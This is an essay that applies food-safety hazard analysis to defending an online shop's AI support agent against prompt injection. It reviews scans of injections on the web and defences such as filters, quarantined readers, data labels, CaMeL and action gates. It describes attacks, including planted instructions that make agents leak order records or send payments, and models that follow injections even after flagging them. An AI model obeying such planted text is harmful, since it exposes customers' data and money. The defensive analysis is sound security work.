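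The true number of injections is certainly higher. A search for known English phrases misses unusual wording and other languages, and Common Crawl has little content that requires a login. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page.

Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so this could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Most of what it found looked like pranks and experiments by individual site owners, with little sign of the more advanced techniques that researchers have published.

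*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) covers only headers, the technical information that a web server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Among 217 million responses, Andrews found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 with injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues had found about 5,400 injections in headers alone. Their sample was more than five times as large, but their counting method probably explains more of the difference. They counted a repeated header once for every page it appeared on, and they counted any header that contained one of their phrases as an injection, without further checks. Signals Corps, the company that published Andrews's scan, later read the guidance files for AI systems on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two. The company sells protection for agents, so it has no obvious motive to undercount.

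Emails matter more than web pages to a support agent, but there seems to be no comparable figure for how often they contain prompt injections. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant.

Raw counts from a detector are not enough to establish what an input was designed to do. Microsoft had a rule for detecting invisible characters used to hide instructions from people but not from AI models. In February 2026 the rule suddenly began to fire much more often, and it kept doing so on weekdays for about three months. The cause was an ordinary phishing campaign, whose sender was using the invisible characters to break up words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them (Microsoft, 2026).

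Some attackers also appear to be after money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Another company, Forcepoint, found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. However, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

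An injection on a page may still fail. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of their collected injections, again by having models summarise the pages. The 13 models followed the injections in 3.9% of runs on plain text, and in 1.1% or fewer when the format preserved more of the page's structure. The commercial closed models followed them in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs across the experiment, a model flagged the injection but still followed it. Most of these injections were crude, and the models had no tools to misuse, so a tailored attack on a working agent could succeed much more often.

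At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent that read 1,000 random web pages a day would come across a recognisable injection about once every four months. But the shop's agent doesn't read at random, and a thief who wants its order records can send it a ticket. The rate on the open web is a useful measure of background contamination but a poor guide to how often someone will attack this shop.

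### Botulism in infant formula

All of these scans looked for known hazards. An outbreak of infant botulism in 2025 shows how a hazard can be left off the list and also missed by the test.

Babies get infant botulism by swallowing spores of the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*, which grow in the gut and release a toxin that weakens the muscles. Most older children and adults can swallow the same spores safely because their gut bacteria stop the spores from growing. The disease is rare. Doctors have long told parents not to give babies honey because it can contain the spores.

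In late 2025, American health officials linked cases of infant botulism to powdered formula from ByHeart, a company with about 1% of the US market. FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025, updated February 2026) gives a final count of 48 cases in 17 states, 28 confirmed and 20 probable. All 48 babies went to hospital, and none died. Earlier reports, including Henderson's *FDA to Begin Testing Infant Formula Products, Ingredients for C. botulinum* (2026), give 51 cases in 19 states. The number fell because officials reviewed the medical records and found that three of the babies had other illnesses.

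Genetic sequencing matched bacteria from organic whole milk powder, an ingredient in ByHeart's infant formula, to bacteria from the formula and from a sick baby. FDA has not established how the powder became contaminated. Investigators found 17 strains across patients, ingredients and finished formula, so a single contamination event seems unlikely. Poor hygiene at ByHeart doesn't seem to be the cause either. FDA had recorded violations at a ByHeart plant in 2023, but *After Infant Botulism Outbreak, FDA Shares Root Cause Analysis Findings* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the investigation did not identify any hygiene failures as contributing to the outbreak.

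The industry had not treated *C. botulinum* in formula as a foreseeable hazard. The lack of precedent seemed to justify that, as did expert guidance. FDA (2026) told formula companies in a letter that this was the first American botulism outbreak definitively tied to formula since doctors identified infant botulism nearly 50 years earlier. Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Applying the Science of Infant Formula Safety* (2026), a report on a meeting of companies, scientists and regulators, says that the lack of known outbreaks was consistent with guidance from an international commission on food microbiology.

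The usual laboratory test looks for a broad group of related bacteria by growing a sample on a plate. The ByHeart investigation showed that formula can contain too few spores for this test to detect, yet enough to make a baby ill. Companies that used the test would have kept getting clean results, which would have seemed to confirm that their formula had no spores. They could not rely on ordinary pasteurisation either, because the spores survive it.

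ByHeart and a dairy trade association paid for the Reagan-Udall project, and both benefit from the view that nobody could have foreseen this. But there was a warning in 2005, when British researchers described a case of infant botulism with a possible link to formula powder. The spores are common in soil and dust, and doctors knew that babies were vulnerable to them. A team that considered anything that could hurt a baby if it got into the powder might well have listed *C. botulinum*, but a team that considered only what had already hurt babies through formula would have left it out.

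FDA itself was slow to decide. In February 2026 Kyle Diamantas, then its deputy commissioner for food, said the agency would start testing formula and ingredients to help determine whether this was a "foreseeable hazard that companies could test for". In June, FDA announced an investigation into a second outbreak, linked to the brand Nara Organics. It later confirmed that the same company, Organic West Milk, had supplied both brands.

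In its July letter, FDA reminded manufacturers that they must analyse the hazards in their ingredients, and told them to find out how suppliers produce those ingredients and control the risks. It repeated a principle from 2023 that if an ingredient will not receive a lethal treatment at the formula plant, its supplier is an extension of the manufacturing process. FDA also supported a request for an international risk assessment and asked the microbiology commission to consider revisiting its advice on testing. But FDA set no limit for spores in the letter, and conceded that there might be no single way to manage them. ByHeart has developed a test that is reportedly 1,000 times as sensitive as the old one.

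Builders of agents could easily make the same mistake by basing their hazard lists on published incidents. Few incidents have been published so far, and several of the best known are demonstrations by researchers. A scan for familiar phrases can also find nothing for the same reason as the plate test. It is safer to ask what the worst possible content in each input could make the agent do, and not to treat a lack of past cases as evidence of safety. If another company has an incident with a tool that the shop also uses, the shop should review and update its own list that day.

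### Bacteria do not read the control plan

The most serious objection to using HACCP for agents is that attackers, unlike bacteria, study the control plan to get around it. Hubert's comparison left out this difference. Spores got past the plate test by chance, but the researchers behind EchoLeak got past Microsoft's controls deliberately. Past frequency is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, because a weakness that nobody used last year may be used every hour once someone finds it.

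Food companies have faced opponents like this too. In 2008, Chinese milk dealers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. Buyers checked the milk against a measurable limit for protein, but they estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, so the dealers chose a contaminant that would pass the test. About 300,000 babies fell ill and at least six died.

To deal with deliberate contamination, the food industry added separate methods, known as food defence. In Britain the main guide is the voluntary PAS 96, which the British Standards Institution first published in 2008. It says that HACCP works well against accidents but that companies have not routinely used it against deliberate attacks. It recommends a parallel procedure called threat assessment critical control points (TACCP), in which a team asks who might want to attack the company, how they would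 do it and where they would succeed. Possible attackers include extortionists, professional criminals and disgruntled employees.

The American equivalent, FDA's intentional adulteration rule (21 CFR 121), is law. FDA issued it in 2016 under a 2011 food safety act. Weinroth and colleagues describe how that act moved the agency's focus from reacting to positive tests towards prevention. The rule covers attacks that aim to harm large numbers of people, and requires larger food companies to write a food defence plan. The plan begins with a vulnerability assessment, which takes the place of the hazard analysis.

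The assessment covers how much damage an attacker could do at each step of production, how easily they could reach the product there, and whether they could succeed. The owner of a system can often judge these without knowing anything about the next attacker. The assessment leaves out how likely an attack is.

### A vulnerability assessment for a delivery note

The same procedure works on paper for an agent. In the online shop, for example, customers can type a note such as "leave it with the neighbour" in the delivery-note field. The note appears whenever the support agent looks up the order, and a developer could easily forget that a stranger wrote it.

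1. **List the steps.** The rule requires a company to assess every point, step or procedure in its process. For the note, the customer types it at the checkout, the database stores it, the harness fetches it with the rest of the order, the model reads it, and the harness carries out whatever the model requests next.

2. **Assume a capable attacker.** The company must consider an attack from inside. FDA's draft guidance describes an attacker who has legitimate access, understands the basics of the operation, and has a lethal contaminant that nobody can see and that survives processing. A plant therefore can't dismiss the threat by pointing to its pasteuriser. The shop should likewise assume that the attacker knows what tools the agent has, and has written a note that gets past the detector and that the model will obey.

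3. **Estimate the harm.** A food company considers how many servings an attacker could contaminate and how ill people would become. For the shop, the harm depends on what the agent can reach. If it can look up only the order that the ticket is about, a bad note might cause one false refund. If it can search all the orders, the same note might expose every customer.

4. **Assess access.** In a factory this means physical access, such as whether someone can open the lid of a mixing tank. Anyone in the world can reach the checkout field for the price of the cheapest item in the shop. Far fewer people can edit notes in the database, but an employee who can may be able to change thousands at once. Only the developers can alter what the harness does with a note.

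5. **Assess the chance of success.** A factory considers whether the attacker could add enough of the contaminant without anyone noticing. The checkout field is worse than most factories in this respect. If it accepts 2,000 characters, there is plenty of room for an instruction, and no employee reads the note before the agent does. The attacker can also place an order, open a ticket, study the reply and try again with different wording.

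6. **Choose the steps to protect, and explain every choice.** The rule calls these "actionable process steps": places where there is a significant vulnerability and where a protective measure is essential. The company must give its reasons in writing for the steps that it leaves out as well as the ones it selects. The shop would probably select the checkout field, because it is so exposed, and the point where the harness carries out the model's requests, because that is where the harm happens. It might leave out the model's reading of the note, on the grounds that it has no dependable way to protect that step.

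The company chooses a protective measure for each selected step. The rest of the plan is much like HACCP, with monitoring, corrective action and verification. The shop could replace the free-text box with a short menu of delivery options, or stop sending the note to the support agent, which rarely needs it. The rule requires a new analysis at least every three years, and sooner after a significant change. An agent may get new tools every month, so the requirement to repeat the analysis after a significant change would matter far more to the shop.

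Food defence is a reasonable answer to the objection, but there is much less evidence for it than for HACCP. Mass poisonings are so rare that it would be almost impossible to show that the rule had prevented one. Food defence also relies heavily on locks, cameras and watchful colleagues. Someone who wants to contaminate a mixing tank has to be in the building and may get only one chance. The shop's checkout form has no comparable protection, and an attacker in another country can try it a hundred times in an afternoon. The shop would have to rely more on limiting what a bad note can do after it has arrived.

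## Critical control points and the steps that can remove a hazard

A list of hazards is useful only if the team can act on it. The second premise was that each hazard has a step that removes it or makes it acceptably rare. Whether that premise holds for agents depends partly on what counts as removing a hazard, which food scientists have disagreed about for decades.

### What makes a control point critical

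A critical control point is a step where control is essential. The international standard, Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969, last revised in 2022), applies the term only to significant hazards. A hazard is significant if it is reasonably likely to reach an unacceptable level without control and the intended use of the food makes control essential.

Most of what keeps a kitchen safe doesn't meet this definition. Prerequisite programmes such as pest control make many hazards less likely and generally don't target a specific one. Buying chicken from a supplier with a good *Salmonella* record is more specific, but it is an ordinary control rather than a critical one, because cooking the chicken will kill any *Salmonella* on it.

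What happens after a failure distinguishes a prerequisite from a critical control point. According to Codex, when staff neglect a hygiene practice, the company usually corrects the practice and takes no action on the food. When a critical control point goes outside its limit, any food made during that time may be unsafe, and the company must have decided in advance what to do with it. In the online shop, developers who are a week late with a security update just install it, but if someone switches off the refund check for an hour, an employee has to review every refund from that hour.

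For the shop's agent, the prerequisites would include software updates, staff passwords, logging, and least privilege, which means giving the agent only the tools and data its job requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes general good practices, such as running the agent's actions in an isolated environment, from six ways to structure an agent so that planted instructions can do little harm. It recommends that every agent follow the general practices as far as possible.

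### The decision tree

To find the critical control points, Codex suggests asking up to four questions about each step where a significant hazard occurs.

1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard to an acceptable level at this step? If so, the step is not a critical control point.
2. Does a specific control for the hazard exist at this step? If not, the step is not a critical control point, and the team looks at later steps.
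3. Will a later step prevent or eliminate the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, that later step should be the critical control point.
4. Can this step do that itself? If so, it is a critical control point. If not, the company has to change the step, the process or the product, and analyse the hazards again.

In the kitchen that cooks chicken, one hazard is *Salmonella*. Good hygiene at delivery can't remove bacteria that are already in the meat. The kitchen could ask for a test certificate, but delivery is not a critical control point because cooking later kills the bacteria. Cooking is a critical control point because the heat is sufficient and no later step would kill them. If the kitchen wanted to serve the chicken raw, no step would control the hazard, and it would have to take the dish off the menu. If two steps control a hazard only in combination, Codex treats both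 as critical.

The questions are harder than they look. The Codex Committee on Food Hygiene's *Proposed Draft Decision Tree* (2022) records that the committee approved the rest of the revised text but sent the diagram back for redrafting. The answers also depend heavily on what the team considers an "acceptable level".

### Eliminating a hazard or reducing it

Dean Cliver, a food safety professor at the University of California, Davis, thought this phrase had ruined the method and that HACCP had become a "fashionable, hollow acronym". His column *HACCP Is Dead*, in the magazine of the Institute of Food Technologists, recalled that the space programme looked for a step, often irradiation, that would prevent or eliminate each hazard. Foods with no adequate control point were not taken into space. When American regulators later made HACCP compulsory, companies had to come up with a critical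 control point for every hazard they identified. Cliver wrote that they sometimes counted a step that only reduced the hazard to an acceptable level, and that this was usually accepted until the next outbreak.

Cliver wanted companies to irradiate raw minced beef and poultry, and believed this could bring the risk to zero. But the difference between eliminating and reducing a hazard is less sharp than the column suggests, because even the five-log treatment that the American juice rule requires is only a very large reduction. Cliver's complaint is stronger as a warning that a company can call any level acceptable if nobody makes it state and defend a number.

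Sperber (2005), in *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table*, argued that the method's success in food processing had created false expectations about farms and other places that have no equivalent of pasteurisation. He proposed calling most of the weaker measures available there prerequisite programmes, and talking about "farm to table food safety" instead of "farm to table HACCP".

Frank Bryan, who had worked on foodborne disease at the US Centers for Disease Control, was more permissive. In Food Safety Magazine's *Beyond HACCP* (2002), he accepted as critical control points any steps that eliminate a hazard, keep it out, stop it from developing, or significantly minimise or delay it. Keeping cooked food above about 54°C stops bacteria from multiplying but doesn't necessarily kill those already there. Refrigeration only delays some bacteria, such as *Listeria*, which can grow at normal fridge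 temperatures. Bryan counted both as critical control points, but complained that the usual decision trees don't record which of these effects a step has.

Bryan also described an abuse that is roughly the opposite of the one that bothered Cliver. Some plants classified many critical operations as prerequisites, which left them with fewer points to monitor. In some, the only critical control point left was the metal detector, which monitored itself. Other companies claimed that someone further down the chain would deal with a hazard, but didn't warn the recipient. This could easily happen with agents. A company that sells software for building agents may assume that its customers will check what the agents do, while the customers assume that the software already checks.

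Bryan's approach is probably the most useful for agents, because it lets a builder include an imperfect step without claiming that it is as reliable as an oven. The strongest kind of control is a kill step, which destroys the hazard wherever it is present without having to detect it first. The four candidates below differ considerably in how close they come to being kill steps. The main test is a planted instruction telling the shop's agent to send order records to a stranger. Prerequisites alone won't stop this, because the agent needs access to orders and email to do its job.

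### A filter on tool outputs

A filter checks what a tool returns before the agent's main model reads it, and blocks or rewrites anything that looks like a planted instruction. The filter is often another language model or a smaller classifier. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, DataFilter, as a specially trained model that receives both the user's instruction and the untrusted text, and tries to remove the hostile parts while keeping what the task needs.

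A filter is a specific control, so if the shop has no better step later on, the filter's status as a critical control point depends on whether it can reduce the hazard to an acceptable level. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that filters make attacks harder because the attacker has to deceive two systems instead of one, but they aren't guaranteed to stop every attack. Measurement is needed to determine how many attacks a filter may miss and how well it holds up against someone trying to beat it.

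A filter can remove only the instructions it recognises, so it isn't a kill step. It can still be a critical control point, just as a metal detector, which also relies on detection, can be one in food production.

Filters also miss most of the other hazards on the shop's list, such as the fake recall notice, because these don't have to contain an instruction.

A filter has the advantage of not ruling out any type of task. Its main drawbacks are mistakes and delay. If a customer pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine, the filter may delete the text the agent needs. *CausalArmor* (2026) tries to limit these problems by waiting until the agent is about to take a privileged action. It then estimates whether untrusted text is driving the decision, and cleans the text only if it is.

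### A quarantined reader

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the agent between two models. A privileged model receives trusted instructions and can use the tools, but it never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model may still follow a planted instruction, but it can't send an email or issue a refund. However, the privileged model usually needs some information about the untrusted text, and an attacker can exploit whatever passes between the two models.

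*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) restricts what can pass from untrusted input to the model with the tools. Software allows through only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false answers, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. This is a kill step for planted instructions, because an instruction to email the order history can't be expressed as "false" or as a 7, so it never reaches the model with the tools and nobody has to detect it.

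Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain the same idea in terms of how much information a value can carry. A true-or-false answer limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit. A choice from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice from eight complaint types carries at most three. A delivery note of 2,000 characters, each chosen from 100 possibilities, can carry 2,000 × log₂ 100, or about 13,300 bits, which is enough for an instruction. Numbers and lists also need a size limit, because a long enough number or list of menu choices could encode a sentence. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason.

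Three agents were built to test how much work an agent could still do without reading the untrusted text itself. A shopping agent received two scores out of ten for each product review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. A scheduling agent received a list of proposed meeting times instead of the other person's email. A bug-fixing agent received a category of bug and the locations of suspicious lines of code instead of the written report.

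| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with reader | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, with reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost no performance, because a few numbers or times contained everything they needed. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks, because the explanation in a bug report contains much of the useful information. Jacob and colleagues tested each agent against one fixed attack. The attacks' zero success rate would be weak evidence for a filter, but it matters less here because the security comes from the design.

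The shop's agent would probably fall somewhere in between. An order number, a type of damage and a refund request all fit on a form. But if a customer complained that the replacement kettle's whistle frightens their dog, the reader would have to choose "other" and pass the ticket to a person.

A partial workaround is for the quarantined model to store free text in a variable. The privileged model can then have the software insert the variable into an email without receiving its contents. This makes summaries possible, but the text still reaches the person or model that reads the email unchanged.

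### A false value in the right form

A fixed-form value can still be false, even though it can't carry an instruction. If the reader reports "arrived broken: true", the customer may have lied, or the ticket may have contained an instruction to answer "true". Either way, the privileged model receives a valid value and may pay the refund. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception, and Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make a quarantined model return an empty summary.

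One reply is that the attacker could achieve as much with an ordinary lie. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could trick the model into answering "yes", but the attacker could have got the same result by submitting a fake invoice.

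This is a good argument as long as each reader sees only one document. If the shop gave a whole day's tickets to a single reader, an instruction in one ticket could change the answers about all the others, which an ordinary lie could not do. The argument is also weaker when lying takes some effort. If the shop asks for a photograph of the damage, a dishonest customer has to produce a convincing one, but would not need to if an instruction could make the reader report "photo shows damage".

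Food has a similar problem. Cooking kills *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria, but a toxin that the bacteria have already produced can survive the heat. Codex gives contamination with this toxin as a case in which a company may have to destroy the food, whereas it could pasteurise and sell some other faulty products. Cooking is still a kill step for the bacteria, but the toxin is a separate hazard and needs its own control, such as keeping the food cold so that the bacteria never produce it.

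The shop's analysis also needs to list false statements as a separate hazard. The quarantined reader has no specific control against them, so the team has to look at later steps. The team could compare the customer's claim with records that the customer can't alter, such as the courier's delivery record and the warehouse's record of returns. For a cheap kettle, asking for it back might cost more than the occasional false claim. Shops already make this kind of judgement, so an acceptable level of the hazard is easier to define here than for leaked addresses.

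### Labels that follow the data

A third option is to let untrusted text in, keep track of where it came from, and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which does this. It gives every piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

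Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the system's rules. One rule allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data has influenced it. Another lets the agent send a message only to people who are permitted to read everything in it.

Under a simple version of this, the shop's agent couldn't issue a refund after reading a ticket, because everything the model wrote from then on would count as untrusted. FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted results in variables, as in Willison's proposal, until the model has to read them. A quarantined model can also extract a true-or-false answer from them, and a rule may then accept that answer.

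Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. Their results include the percentages of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
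| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks without checks, but no attacks succeeded against either agent with checks, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. However, the average completion rate across the four settings was about 84% for the unprotected agent and 50% for FIDES. Using a stronger model, o1, closed some of the gap and raised the completion rate for travel from 41% to 68%.

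Some of the lost tasks were ones the rules were meant to prevent. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow somebody else's instructions in it, for example by paying a bill.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines labels with a fixed plan. The privileged model writes a short program for the whole task before it sees any untrusted data, and an interpreter runs it and checks each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and FIDES as versions of Willison's two-model design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The program reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them. A planted calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what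 the email says.

Writing the plan first causes problems when the data contains something unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this with newer models on 112 professional tasks that a main agent divides among specialised ones. When every agent used CaMeL, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program, so it can't add a tool when it discovers it needs one, as an ordinary agent can. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) also observes that CaMeL needs the user's confirmation to proceed and can't replan on its own.

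In Bryan's terms, labels stop a hazard from developing, much as hot holding does. The planted instruction is still there, but it can't cause a forbidden action. Labels are also the most direct control for confidential data, because they can stop one customer's details from reaching another even when no attacker is involved.

However, a label works only because a later step refuses a tool call, so under the Codex rule on combined controls, both the labelling and the refusal are critical. The labelling is easy to get wrong. For example, a developer who marked the shop's whole order database as trusted would let customers' delivery notes influence refunds. Costa and colleagues avoided this by labelling individual fields.

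### A gate in front of the tools

An action gate is software that sits between the model and its tools, and allows or refuses each request. Before a refund, the shop's gate could check that the order exists, that it belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, that the shop hasn't already refunded it, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid.

The gate applies these rules regardless of why the model made the request. The same check can therefore stop a planted instruction, a mistake by the model, and a double refund caused by an out-of-date order record, as long as the gate checks the payment system directly. The gate is also the last step before the harm, so the shop can't rely on a later step to catch the problem. If the gate can reduce the hazard enough, it is a critical control point.

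Email is harder to control than refunds. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email at all, an injected instruction can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message. The gate would have to restrict the recipient to the address on the order and the contents to information about that order, and it would need labels to check the contents reliably.

The rules can also come from the task itself. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses a separate model that receives only the user's instructions and lists the actions the task should require. The gate compares each proposed action with that list. On the InjecAgent benchmark, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 72.8% to zero, with a false positive rate of 1.49%.

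This is hard to apply directly to customer support, where the person making the request is the customer, whose ticket is untrusted. The shop would have to supply the list of permitted actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a strict version, the action-selector pattern, in which the model only matches a request to one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. It could send a customer a link to their last order or to the password-change page, but it couldn't look up an order and then decide whether to refund it.

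*INFUSE* (2026) reports less encouraging results for agents that run commands on a computer. One gate, based on a least-privilege system called Progent, reduced the task completion rate by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. A simplified gate in the style of CaMeL reduced task completion less but left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations of the two systems.

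The type of tool may explain much of the difference. A command line can do almost anything, so rules strict enough to stop attacks also block a lot of legitimate work. A refund tool does one thing and needs only an order number and an amount. This suggests that builders can make a gate more effective by replacing broad tools with narrow ones. Codex requires this kind of process change when no existing step controls the hazard well enough.

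The second premise therefore holds for only some of the shop's hazards. A quarantined reader can keep planted instructions away from the model that has the tools, if the shop accepts that some tickets won't fit on the form. A gate can stop refunds to people who never bought anything. No step identified so far can reliably catch a convincing lie about a cracked lid. If the shop couldn't tolerate a hazard like that, it would have to take the refund tool away from the agent, as NASA left behind any food it couldn't make safe.

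### When every step works

The decision tree assumes that a team can assign each hazard to a step. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, instead treats safety as a property of the whole system, where safety depends on how people, software and organisations interact (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, *From Silos to Systems*). Older methods, including the failure mode and effects analysis from which HACCP partly derives, look for individual failures and the chains of events that follow.

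An STPA analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of what controls what, with commands going one way and feedback the other. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, or to give it at the wrong time, and then works out how that could happen. In the shop, an out-of-date order record could cause a double refund even if the agent, the database and the refund tool all worked as designed.

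Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL, without any optional rules about where data could go. The user asked the main agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither agent changed its plan, but the main agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled notifications and treated the request as coming from its user. The third agent sent the message to Julie and also emailed the data to the attacker.

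The researchers also proved that this weakness is general. Suppose one agent in such a hierarchy has a tool that returns untrusted data. If there is another agent below it, some request will make it use the tool and include the result in an instruction to that agent. If there is only an agent above it, some request will make that agent ask for the data and send it back down in a new instruction. In both cases, untrusted text ends up where an agent expects a trusted instruction, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes only that users can make requests that chain tools together like this.

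The best defense of HACCP is that the handoff between agents is a step too. Under Codex, a flow diagram should show how steps interact as well as their order, and include any material that goes back through the process. Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair is also a control at the handoff. It gives each request one channel for trusted instructions and another for data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

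Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the repair. Older models accounted for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, although stronger attacks might have succeeded. On the 112 professional tasks, the repair reduced the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

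This defence of HACCP is fair, but it is much easier to make once somebody has found the problem. A team that drew each agent as a box and marked it "secure" might never have examined the arrows between the boxes. STPA directs attention to those arrows, so a builder could reasonably find hazards with STPA, then use HACCP to decide where to control each one, who checks the control and what happens when it fails. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, including a tool for predicting sepsis in premature babies, which shows that the analysis is feasible but not that it reduces harm.

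Some interactions would be hard to control even with both methods. In several of the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates requested, so it returned data for similar ones. The main agent, which had written its program in advance, carried on with the wrong data. There was no attacker, and the agents broke no security rule. A builder could add a check that the dates match, but would have to anticipate that particular mismatch.

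## Critical limits and how much risk they leave

The third premise was that a measurable limit can show whether a control point is working. It is easy to check whether the limit is met, but harder to know how much of the hazard remains when it is. Food companies have worked on this problem for much longer than developers of AI agents have.

### From a thermometer to a count of survivors

Microbiologists measure the effect of a treatment in logs. One log is a tenfold cut, so two logs leave one bacterium in a hundred and five logs leave one in 100,000. The scale suits heat because, at a steady temperature, heat kills roughly the same share of the remaining bacteria every minute. To find that share, a laboratory adds a large number of bacteria to samples of the food, heats the samples for different lengths of time and counts the survivors. The time that each tenfold cut takes is the D-value.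 If N₀ bacteria go into the heat, then N remain after *t* minutes:

log₁₀ N = log₁₀ N₀ − t / D

The American juice rule requires a five-log reduction and leaves the processor to find a time and temperature that achieve it. For apple juice, FDA's guidance suggests 71°C (160°F) for six seconds or 82°C (180°F) for 0.3 seconds. During production, staff watch a thermometer and the pump speed, which determines how long the juice stays hot.

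Canned food needs much more heat, because *Clostridium botulinum* spores are very heat-resistant. Their D-value is about 0.21 minutes at 121°C. Canners of low-acid foods such as beans aim for a twelve-log reduction, which at that temperature takes 12 × 0.21, or about 2.5 minutes, at the slowest-heating point in the can. If every can started with one spore, about one can in a trillion would still contain one afterwards. At 111°C the D-value is ten times as long, so the same reduction takes about 25 minutes.

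Microbiologists measure the first several logs of the twelve-log reduction and extrapolate the rest, because no laboratory could open a trillion cans to confirm it. This is reasonable as long as the spores in next year's beans are about as heat-resistant as the ones tested.

The two targets differ partly because of what happens after the treatment. A spore that survives in a can of beans may have months at room temperature to multiply and produce toxin. Bacteria have much less opportunity to grow in cold, acidic juice. An agent that saves what it reads for later is more like the can, because a malicious input that gets past the controls may still cause harm long afterward.

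### Structural and statistical limits

Limits for agents come in two kinds. A structural limit is a condition that the system either meets or doesn't, such as "no untrusted text reaches the model that calls tools". The shop's refund ceiling and the fixed form of a quarantined reader's answers are also structural limits.

A statistical limit is a threshold on a classifier's score. Suppose a filter scores every document from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles an injection, and the shop blocks anything that scores 0.8 or more. The harness can easily check the score, but the threshold alone doesn't show how many attacks will get through. To estimate that, the developers have to run the filter on known attacks and count how many score below 0.8. This estimate holds only if future attacks resemble the known ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 will catch more attacks but also block more harmless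 documents.

Structural limits are clearer, but they can fail all at once. If the shop sent every ticket through a quarantined reader but forgot that the order database contains customers' delivery notes, its log would show a perfect record for tickets while strangers' text reached the main model through the notes. Assigning a structural limit a log reduction therefore makes little sense. It stops the hazard completely, but only on the routes it covers, so most of the work is making sure that the flow diagram shows every route.

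A statistical limit lets some of the hazard through even when everything is working, so the company has to decide how much it can accept.

### The food safety objective

The International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods has a formula for this:

H₀ − ΣR + ΣI ≤ FSO

Every term is a base-10 logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

- H₀ is the level of the hazard at the start.
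- ΣR is the sum of all the reductions along the way.
- ΣI is the sum of all the increases, through growth or fresh contamination.
- FSO is the food safety objective, the highest level of the hazard that is acceptable when someone eats the food.

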